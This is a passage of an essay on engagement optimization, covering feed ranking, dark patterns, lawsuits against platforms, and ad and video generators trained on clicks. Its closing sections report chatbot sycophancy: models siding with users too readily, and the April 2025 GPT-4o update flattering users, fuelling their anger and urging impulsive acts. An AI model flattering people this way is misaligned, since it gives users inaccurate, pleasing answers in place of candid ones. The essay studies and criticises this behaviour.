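People with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild patterns. The aggressive patterns noticeably worsened participants' mood, while the mild ones did not, which makes mild patterns the better choice for most companies. An A/B test that counted only sign-ups would favor the aggressive version, but a company that also tracked complaints would probably choose a design that people did not notice or resent.

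The second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, tested dark patterns separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction raised acceptance most. Loaded wording and claims about what other people were doing had a moderate effect, and "must act now" messages had none. Nobody paid anything in this survey, so the exact rates may not carry over to real purchases. But the results show that people can accept an offer because of its layout, a nearly textbook case of influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

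### How a feed ranks posts

A social media company has far more posts to show than anyone will read, so it has to put them in order. For each candidate post, a model trained on past behavior predicts the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it or watch it to the end. The company multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,p_{\text{like}} + w_{\text{repost}}\,p_{\text{repost}} + w_{\text{reply}}\,p_{\text{reply}} + \dots$$

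The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed, and whatever the user does next becomes new training data.

The weights can rank an insulting post above one the user is more likely to like. When Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, whether the reply was furious or kind. Asking to see less of something had a weight of −74. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a photo of a friend's new dog, a 1 percent chance of reposting it and a 0.5 percent chance of replying. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.07, or about 0.13. An insulting post about the party she votes for has only a 3 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a repost, but a 3 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.43. Adding a 0.1 percent chance that she asks to see less of it lowers its score to 0.36, which is still nearly three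 times the photo's.

TikTok's ranking has also relied on viewing time. *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (Smith, 2021) includes a simplified formula from an internal company document. The formula had the same form as Twitter's, but one term was the time the user was expected to spend watching the video.

Other features make it easier to keep watching or to come back. Autoplay and infinite scroll remove the moment when a person would have to choose to continue, and notifications are prompts in Fogg's sense. Good videos also turn up unpredictably, like wins on a slot machine. *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) had some of its 76 participants switch autoplay off, and they watched less per day and in shorter sessions.

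In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues varied how 237 people received their notifications for two weeks. Those who got them in three daily batches felt more attentive and more in control than those who got them as usual. But those who got none felt more anxious, apparently because they worried about missing something.

Ranking itself also increases use. From late September to late December 2020, around the US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), these users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook, and about a tenth less on Instagram, than users who kept the ranked feed. Their political attitudes did not change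 measurably.

Studies that switch off a feed's ranking may understate its influence, because some of its effects persist. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023 with nearly 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter. Switching from the newest-first feed to the ranked one raised engagement and moved some political opinions to the right. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

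### Engagement and what users say they want

People may use a product more because they like it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the top tweets from 806 users' ranked feeds, along with the newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated both sets without knowing which was which, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

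Among political tweets, 62 percent of those in Twitter's ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the newest-first feed. Hostility toward the other political side appeared in 46 percent of the ranked political tweets and 38 percent of the newest-first ones. Users said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about that side. They slightly preferred the ranked selection for tweets overall, but they did not prefer the political tweets it picked. So the ranking was worse at finding what people wanted when the material was provocative.

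The researchers also reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility but showed people less content from the other political side. Users may also have found the reordered feed disappointing, because people who tell a survey that they want fewer angry posts may be describing the person they would like to be, just as people overstate how many vegetables they eat. Neither ratings nor clicks are conclusive evidence of what somebody really wants, and a gap between them shows only that a company cannot substitute one for the other.

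### How much use comes from weak self-control

A better test is whether people will restrict their own future behavior. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) did this in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. It covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, the researchers offered one randomly chosen group the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that using them is partly a habit. Another group received no payment for using less but could set daily limits on each app, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day. This group used the apps 22 minutes a day less, a reduction of 16 percent that lasted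 through the twelve weeks of the study. People who were happy with their use would have had no reason to set limits that restricted it.

The researchers then fitted a model of a person who forms habits, gives in to temptation and only partly foresees doing so. It predicted that an otherwise identical person without self-control problems would use social media 31 percent less. That estimate depends on the model, whereas the 16 percent comes directly from the experiment. It also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking or autoplay, since people have trouble putting down novels too. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument that time spent shows how much people value a product. On these figures, a company that rewarded every extra minute would be rewarding many minutes users would have preferred to spend elsewhere.

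### Short videos and attention

People may even misjudge what will entertain them from one minute to the next. In *Fast-forward to boredom* (2024), Tam and Inzlicht had participants either watch a single ten-minute video or spend ten minutes switching freely among shorter ones. Participants expected switching to make them less bored, but it made them more bored. The pattern was not equally clear in all seven experiments. Still, such switching is a plausible everyday example of pursuing something without enjoying it, and a company that measured only swipes would count it as a success.

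The evidence that short videos damage attention is mostly correlational. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies, with about 98,000 participants in total, and found that heavier users of short videos tended to have poorer attention, with a correlation of −0.38. That is fairly large for this kind of research, but people who already find it hard to concentrate may be more drawn to short videos.

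Experiments can separate the two explanations, though existing ones are small or indirect. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) interrupted 60 people during a task in which they had to remember to respond to certain words. During the break, each person used TikTok, Twitter or YouTube, or did nothing. Only those who used TikTok did worse afterwards. This shows a short-term effect on remembering what one meant to do, but it is little evidence about attention over months or years.

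In a larger experiment, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks (*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, 2025). They could still call, text and go online on a computer. Sustained attention improved by about as much as it typically declines over ten years of aging, and mood and mental health improved too. But only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The block removed maps, news and email as well as social media, and participants knew what the researchers hoped to find.

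Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in the *NeuroImage* paper *Neuroanatomical and functional substrates of the short video addiction*, scanned the brains of 111 students who had completed a questionnaire about symptoms of short-video addiction. Students with higher scores tended to have more gray matter in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps people weigh rewards, and in the cerebellum. A second paper in the same journal, *Loss aversion and evidence accumulation in short-video addiction* (2025), linked higher scores to less concern about losing money in a gambling task. Neither study followed people over time, so neither can show that videos changed anyone's brain.

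### Small average effects and the dispute over addiction

People feel slightly better on average when they leave Facebook or Instagram, which suggests that feeds don't badly harm most of their users. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. A later experiment with about 35,000 people, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), found gains of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski calculated that technology use accounts for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being.

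These averages could hide serious harm to a few people, much as average gambling losses hide the far larger losses of problem gamblers. They also describe people who leave a network while their friends stay on it. Still, the small gains from quitting count against the view that feeds make the typical user miserable.

In the 2020 study, the median person wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows that part of this amount may reflect fear of being left out, not only the pleasure or usefulness people get from the platform. The college students in its experiment wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month while others stayed, but they would have paid $28 to have themselves and most of their fellow students deactivated together.

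Researchers disagree about whether heavy social media use should be called an addiction. Social media addiction is not a diagnosis in the standard American manual of mental disorders. *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (Anderson and Wood, 2025) found that 18 percent of a sample of adult Instagram users thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2 percent had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. Getting people to think of their use as an addiction also made them feel less able to control it. Anderson and Wood regard most heavy use as habit.

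The label "addiction" matters less for judging manipulation than it does in court, where a plaintiff has to show an injury. Despite its title, *Digital Addiction*, by Allcott and colleagues, mainly finds that people use these apps more than they themselves would choose, which can also be true of a habit.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces the law against these platforms, can therefore win a case by showing that a company took too few precautions, without proving that an app injured a particular person.

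TikTok Lite, a version of the app, gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, which they could exchange for vouchers. In August 2024, TikTok made a concession to the Commission by agreeing to withdraw these rewards from the EU permanently. In its main case against TikTok, opened in February 2024, the Commission issued a preliminary finding on February 6, 2026, that the app's addictive design broke the law. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA* that the Commission objected in particular to infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode" by rewarding them with new content. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

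On November 6 the Commission objected that the more someone interacts with one type of video on TikTok, the more of it the feed recommends (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Officials said that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking before (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, 2026). TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems, but the Commission thinks the company neither analyzed them properly nor did enough about them.

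The Commission wants TikTok to change its ranking formula. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that TikTok would have to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and stop relying on viewing time. It would also have to make its controls easier to find. The Commission considers the existing "not interested" button ineffective. Milli and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that the ranking change would help, though they studied political tweets rather than videos about depression. Most people rarely tell an app what they want, however, so TikTok would have much less data to work with.

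TikTok says the new findings are "fundamentally inaccurate". It can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its annual revenue. Dittmer (2026) discussed the November finding in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* ten days after the announcement, when the finding was still preliminary. She notes that it closely matches research by Amnesty International, which found that the feed can draw children who watch videos about mental health toward depressive and suicidal content.

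### The trials in the United States

American plaintiffs have instead sued the companies for harm already done. Thousands of individuals, more than 1,000 school districts and nearly every state have filed claims against Meta, YouTube's owner Google, TikTok or Snap. Because there are so many claims, judges pick a few test cases, called bellwethers, to show how juries respond and what the other claims might be worth.

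The first individual test case went to trial in Los Angeles in February 2026. A young woman alleged that her addiction to social media had led to depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $4.2 million from Meta and $1.8 million from Google, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What's the latest in the trials over claims social media is hurting children?* (2026). The verdict rests on the products' design and its effect on one person's health. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, as MediaPost reported in *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta has appealed.

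Critics dispute both the science and the law behind this verdict. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise...* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers got around this protection by describing decisions about other people's posts as product defects. Product design is hard to separate from users' posts. A notification at 2 a.m. is plainly the company's own doing, but infinite scroll holds people only if they want to see the next post, so its effect depends partly on what users have posted.

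A jury in New Mexico reached a larger verdict against Meta in March, but it is weaker evidence about addictive design because the state had accused the company of failing to protect young people from sexual exploitation and of misleading consumers about safety. The jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. A judge later ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance by harming children and ordered it to pay another $567 million and introduce safety measures. Meta said it would appeal.

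In August, Meta faced juries in Tennessee and California. Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company wanted teenagers to open the app more often, not to spend more total time on it. He conceded that total time had been rising. *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*, also from Law360, reports that a Meta safety executive could not rule out addiction to Instagram but saw evidence only of "problematic use".

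On August 26, days into the California trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit teenagers' daily time and late-night access (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The company admitted no wrongdoing. The maximum payment is roughly one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Some lawyers object that courts would have struck down several of the changes as unconstitutional if a law had required them (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids or a Digital Rights Risk?*).

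Other cases have also ended in settlements. The companies agreed to pay $27 million to a school district in rural Kentucky before its June trial, and TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million. A second individual trial in Los Angeles, planned for July, never began. Another was about to start in November, with jury selection already under way, when the last of the four companies settled with the two teenage plaintiffs (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused depression, eating disorders*, 2026).

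The law professor Carolina Rossini notes in Bansal's *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (2026) that these settlements are not admissions of liability and set no precedent. Another law professor, Gregory Dickinson, thinks the companies have decent defenses, mainly because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature caused her harm. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win because they fear an enormous verdict from an unsympathetic jury. The experiments on self-control show that people on average use these apps more than they would choose to, but not which feature is responsible or whether it made a particular teenager ill, so plaintiffs would still find it hard to prove causation.

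## Advertisements and videos generated from click data

A social media feed can only show posts that already exist. Meta, Kuaishou and ByteDance have removed that limit for some of their advertising by using click data to train the models that write the ads or make the videos. Advertisers have long tested several versions of the same ad, so the companies already know a lot about which versions people click.

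### Ad text trained on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests alternative wordings for advertisers' text. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an ad at once. Meta's delivery system then favors the versions that perform best. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, learned by imitating a curated set of ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer model, AdLlama, which also learned from clicks.

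The training data came from advertisers who had tried several wordings of an ad without changing its picture, title or target audience. The researchers paired these wordings and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better of the two. They then trained a reward model to give each text a score r, so that for texts A and B

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

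If A scores 0.2 higher than B, for example, the predicted chance that A gets the higher click-through rate is 55 percent. The researchers also tried predicting click-through rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

In the second step, a generator based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 rewrites ads, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring rewrites more likely. The objective includes the usual KL penalty for drift. It also penalizes length, because the generator otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. Long ads may attract more clicks, or the reward model may have overrated them.

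From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had learned only by imitation. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Click-through rates were 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), rising from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, or two more clicks per thousand views. The estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from under 1 percent to about 13 percent.

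Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more ad variations (19.9 per advertiser instead of 16.8), but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions. But more versions of each ad also give the delivery system more to choose from, much as in best-of-n sampling, so some of the extra clicks may come from the number of versions rather than better wording.

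AdLlama was trained once, on old records, and advertisers still chose which texts to run, so it was not a closed loop. The researchers suggest training later models on the results of the ads they generate, which would close the loop. They also acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. A teasing line about what happens on page 40, for example, might bring the bookshop many visitors without selling any books.

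### Video ads made from predicted interests

*Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes whole video ads for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The paper's example user is a woman aged 25 to 34 whose profile suggests an interest in baby care, household essentials, good-value shopping and life as a young mother.

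The system describes each video with eight codes, four for content and four for style, each chosen from a list of 8,192. A recommender model takes the woman's profile and her past behavior on the platform and predicts the codes of a video she would respond to. Kuaishou passes these codes and details of the product to a second model, which writes a script that sets out each shot, its camera movement and its pacing. An ordinary recommender would instead look for an existing video with similar codes.

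A language model then turns the script into an advertisement in three stages. It plans the pictures first, then speech and music to match them, and finally subtitles, effects and an appeal to buy. At each stage it can use other tools, including video generators. The researchers call these stages agents, although the same model performs all three with different instructions. The model can revise the result up to twice.

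Reinforcement learning tunes this process with the following reward, in which f stands for user feedback, a for alignment with the viewer's interests and q for video quality:

$$R = R_f - \lambda_a \max(0,\, \tau_a - R_a) - \lambda_q \max(0,\, \tau_q - R_q)$$

Training maximizes user feedback, which combines recorded clicks, likes and purchases with predictions from the platform's ranking models, because real responses are sparse and arrive late. Alignment and quality act as constraints, so a video loses points if it falls below a threshold τ on either but gains nothing by exceeding it. The penalty weights λ adjust during training according to how far videos miss the thresholds.

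Suppose one video scores 0.90 for feedback but misses the quality threshold by 0.10, and λ is 2. Its reward is 0.70, which is lower than the reward for a video that scores 0.75 for feedback and meets both thresholds. For the model that plans the videos, the researchers set each threshold 1.1 standard deviations above the average score before reinforcement learning. If scores follow a normal distribution, about one in seven of the earlier videos would have met each threshold.

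These constraints do not protect the viewer from manipulation. "Quality" covers how the video looks and sounds and how well its effects fit. "Interest alignment" measures whether the video matches her predicted tastes, not whether watching it is good for her. An ad for something she can't afford could satisfy both constraints if it is well made and matches those tastes.

In an A/B test, the full system raised ad revenue by 1.87 percent over a strong recommender that chose from existing videos. Personalized video generation appears to account for only about half of this gain, although Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to it. The new codes alone, used to choose among existing videos, raised revenue by 0.90 percent. Adding generation and its training raised it by a further 0.96 percent. The paper gives no margin of error for any of these figures.

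The system cannot yet make a video while someone waits. It predicts a viewer's codes in about a tenth of a second but takes about three minutes to make the video, so Kuaishou prepares videos ahead of time and stores them by code. If a stored video has the right content but the wrong style, the viewer gets that one and the missing style goes into a queue. If none has the right content, the viewer gets the nearest match. The woman in the example may therefore see an ad made for someone else with similar predicted tastes. Her reaction helps tune later ads for many people, not the next one she sees.

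### Learning from generated ads

*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a closed loop. The system makes video ads for TikTok, and people's responses to those ads train the model that plans them. The model first chooses among more than a dozen strategies, such as replacing the music in an advertiser's existing video, remixing several clips or generating new footage. It then writes detailed instructions for the video tools, which can include a new storyboard modeled on the ads that perform best on TikTok.

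To collect training data, ByteDance reserved some of TikTok's ad traffic and showed users 12 generated versions of each product's ad at random. Random display matters because the usual delivery system might show each version to different people, and one version might then get more clicks only because its audience was keener. For each product, the researchers paired the version with the highest click-through rate with the one with the lowest. They collected a million such pairs in a month and trained a reward model to predict which version in each pair had the higher rate.

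The reward model picked the winner in only 60.85 percent of test pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers think this is partly because it has no information about the viewers. Chance probably matters too. The researchers included any video with at least 1,000 views. If a video's true click-through rate were 3 percent, the standard error after 1,000 views would be about 0.54 percentage points. Among 12 such videos, the highest measured rate would exceed the lowest by about 1.8 points on average through chance alone, and no model could predict that difference from the videos.

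Misleading videos can attract clicks, so ByteDance trained a second reward model to detect clickbait and technical defects. It was trained on 9,000 pairs of videos on which three human annotators had agreed. On new pairs, it matched the annotators' choices 69.5 percent of the time but picked the video with more clicks only 53.3 percent of the time. Human judgments of ad quality were thus a poor guide to what the audience clicked, although chance also makes clicks hard to predict.

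The researchers then compared three ways of training the model that writes the instructions. The table shows how often the two reward models scored each version's videos above those made before reinforcement learning.

| Reward used in training | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on predicted quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

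Training on clicks alone did not lower the quality score, which is some evidence against the fear that optimizing for clicks always makes videos worse. But the scores came from the same reward models used in training, so the table does not show what viewers would think of the videos.

An A/B test on TikTok users provides better evidence. The version trained on both rewards had a click-through rate 2.72 percent higher than the same system before reinforcement learning. The share of clicks that led to a purchase or another action the advertiser wanted rose by 2.63 percent. Together, these increases amount to about 5.4 percent more such actions per view. If the extra clicks had come mostly from clickbait, a smaller share of them should have led to purchases. The ads seem to have become better at selling, though the test does not show whether buyers were happy with what they bought.

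### Simulated viewers

Real viewers respond slowly, and watching one video may change how they respond to the next, so a company cannot test eight videos on the same person in exactly the same state. It could do so with a simulated person. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained a language model on anonymized records from a short-video platform. The model predicts whether a user will like, share, save or dislike a new video, and what she might comment, based on a description of the video and up to 150 of her past responses.

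The simulator can then act as a reward model for each user. In the experiment, a smaller model read a person's history of product reviews and proposed eight items, and the simulator predicted how many stars the person would give each one. Reinforcement learning made the smaller model more likely to propose items with higher predicted ratings. It later identified a user's preferred book among several candidates 41.9 percent of the time, compared with 39.9 percent for a similar model trained with a general-purpose reward model.

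The smaller model only recommends existing items, but a company could apply the same method to a model that generates new ones. The simulator's accuracy would limit how well this worked. It predicted responses to videos correctly 70.3 percent of the time on average, only about three percentage points better than the same language model before this training. Its predicted ratings for films correlated 0.70 with the real ones. The researchers also simulated ten rounds of recommendations, in which their method earned the highest total reward, but that reward came from the simulator.

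No live users took part in these experiments. The paper's ethics statement warns that people could use simulated rewards to optimize for addictive behavior, and says the researchers focus on long-term satisfaction instead. But a company using the method can choose which predicted responses to reward, so it could also use the simulator to help maximize likes or shares.

### How large the gains are

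Gains of a few percent are modest, but all three companies were trying to improve systems they had already optimized. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* reports that Meta's largest update yet to the ranking of its short videos raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15 percent. A company that celebrates a gain of that size is unlikely to ignore one of 2 percent, although revenue, clicks and sessions are different measures and the figures aren't directly comparable.

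The AdLlama and TikTok tests show that training a generator on people's reactions makes it draw more of those reactions than a similar generator without that training. They do not show whether the trained generator beats the best ads made by people. Kuaishou's test comes closest to answering that, because it compared generated videos with a strong system for choosing existing ones. The generated videos did about 1 percent better, which suggests that generating videos can beat choosing existing ones, but not by much so far. Kuaishou's system already runs on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, so scale is not an obstacle, at least for videos made in advance.

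Meta's test, Kuaishou's test and the TikTok test don't report arousal, regret or viewers' welfare. An ad that performs better might tell a parent about a cheaper stroller, or it might make her anxious enough to buy one she doesn't need, and both would count as successes. Data on refunds and requests to hide an ad would help distinguish these cases, and companies could collect it cheaply.

### Why better videos may carry more clickbait

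*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) presents a mathematical model of creators competing for recommendations. In the model, a creator can raise engagement by improving a video or by adding tricks, such as a misleading headline. Viewers enjoy quality and dislike tricks, but tricks take less effort to raise engagement. The platform recommends the most engaging video that the viewer is willing to watch, meaning one that is at least as good for her as doing something else.

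In an invented example, a viewer's benefit from a video is 1 + quality − tricks, and she watches if this is not negative. Engagement is quality + tricks. A video with quality 1 can carry up to 2 units of tricks before she leaves, for an engagement of 3. A video with quality 3 can carry 4 units and reach 7. The better video gets recommended, and it also contains more tricks. A creator who uses fewer tricks than the viewer will tolerate could do better by replacing some quality with tricks, which cost less to produce. Competition therefore pushes creators to add tricks until the viewer gets no benefit.

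Immorlica and colleagues find that quality and tricks tend to rise together, a pattern they also found in Twitter data collected by Milli and colleagues. If it also holds for generated ads, a minimum standard of quality like Kuaishou's will not keep tricks out, because viewers will tolerate more of them in a more attractive video. Penalizing clickbait directly, as ByteDance does, makes more sense.

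In the model, optimizing for engagement can also leave viewers worse off than recommending videos at random. In the example, random recommendation gives creators no reason to spend money on quality or tricks, so the viewer gets a plain video, which is worth 1 to her instead of 0. The platform can lose too, because once creators respond to its choices, rewarding engagement can produce less engagement than rewarding quality would. Making tricks more expensive can even lower the average quality of what people watch.

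These results show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur. A platform usually cannot measure quality separately from tricks, so rewarding quality alone is not a ready alternative. The model also assumes that viewers know in advance how much they will benefit from a video and never watch one that makes them worse off. The experiments on self-control in social media suggest that people do watch such videos, so optimizing for engagement could do them more harm than the model predicts.

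The theory does not cover generators that the platform trains itself. Such a generator could make high-quality content easier to produce, which might benefit viewers, or make tricks easier to produce and test. The effect on viewers would depend on which of these changes was larger, and the ad tests did not measure either one.

### Feeds made only of AI video

In autumn 2025, Meta and OpenAI launched feeds of AI-generated videos. Meta's Vibes came first, and OpenAI's Sora app followed on September 30, announced in *Sora 2 is here* (2025). On both, users describe a video, the generator makes it, and a ranking system determines who sees it. From what the companies have said, viewers' reactions affected the ranking but did not train the generator. The two products were therefore more like TikTok, with videos that were much cheaper to make, than like AdLlama.

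Fortune (2025) reported fears at Sora's launch that a flood of "AI slop" would crowd out human creativity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared some of this concern. In a launch post that Messina quoted on Product Hunt, Altman warned of people "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL is reinforcement learning). He said he wanted most users to look back over six months and feel that their lives were better for using Sora. This goal is much closer to considered well-being than viewing time is, but it is not publicly known whether Sora met it.

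In *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), OpenAI said it designed the feed's ranking to favor creativity and active participation over passive scrolling. Users could tell the feed what they were in the mood for, and parents could turn off personalization and control continuous scrolling for their teenagers. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the team reported that nearly all users made a video on their first day and that 70 percent made one when they returned. These figures suggest that people did more than watch, but they don't show how many came back, how long they stayed, or whether they were glad to have spent the time.

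OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped Sora because it used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* also describes Sora as one of several "side projects" that OpenAI cut because they needed so many servers. Constantin's headline suggests that Sora ended because it was too hard to put down, but the three-hour session that led Altman to delete an app was on TikTok, which he had been studying for Sora's development. The closure is therefore not evidence about how hard generated video is to stop watching.

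Sora may return as a tool for filmmakers. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI was in talks in October to hand the model to a startup whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The two sides had not settled the terms.

There is little public information about how people use Vibes. Dorn (2025) asked in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* whether TikTok's format could work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. Comparing viewing times for Vibes and ordinary short videos would help answer that question, especially if Meta randomly assigned users to one or the other.

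There is some evidence that people will pay for AI-generated short dramas. Sầm and Trần (2026), in *Chuyên gia*, interviewed viewers in Vietnam, where people watch these dramas on TikTok and YouTube. One woman said she would pay 50,000 to 60,000 dong, about $2, to keep watching a drama that had gripped her. Another watched only free ones but would consider paying if a drama stopped at an exciting point halfway through an episode. Experts in the article warn that recommendation algorithms learn viewers' tastes and habits, which can make it harder for people to control their time and spending. Cliffhangers held audiences long before AI, however, and a few interviews cannot show how common this willingness to pay is or whether anyone trained the generators on viewers' reactions.

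## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot writes for one reader at a time, who may show that she liked a reply by pressing a thumbs-up button, choosing it over another answer, continuing to talk or coming back the next day. Developers can use all of these as reaction signals, but they mostly measure how pleasant a reply was rather than how useful it turned out to be. Someone who asks whether to leave her job can rate the advice within seconds, long before she finds out whether it was good.

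### How approval becomes a reward

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model to imitate good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The score for each response combines reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it.

Developers have usually paid annotators to judge answers, but users' ratings are free and let a company adapt the chatbot to each user's tastes. Users usually rate one answer at a time, so their ratings don't provide the paired comparisons that Meta used for its ad texts. Kahneman-Tversky optimization is a training method that learns from single approvals and disapprovals instead.

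The weight given to each signal can determine whether training favors candor or flattery. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding over a quarrel. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the company's main reward and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.4w and 0.5 + 0.9w. The candid answer has the higher total when w is below 0.6. Above that, training favors flattery, even though users' tastes have not changed.

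Users' approval can also shape a chatbot without being part of the training reward. Companies build several versions of a model, compare them in A/B tests and release the one that users prefer. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of single outputs.

### Why flattery scores well

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had voted against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

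People tend to like flattering answers. In two experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated flattering responses about 9 percent higher in quality than less flattering ones and were more willing to use the flattering model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabeled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the affirming chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objective advice.

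These results show that training on approval would reward flattery, but they don't show that such training made the 11 models sycophantic. Some of their sycophancy may come from the human writing they were first trained on. OpenAI's experience with one update is more direct evidence of the effects of training on approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The changes involved fresher data, the chatbot's memory of its users and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

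The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

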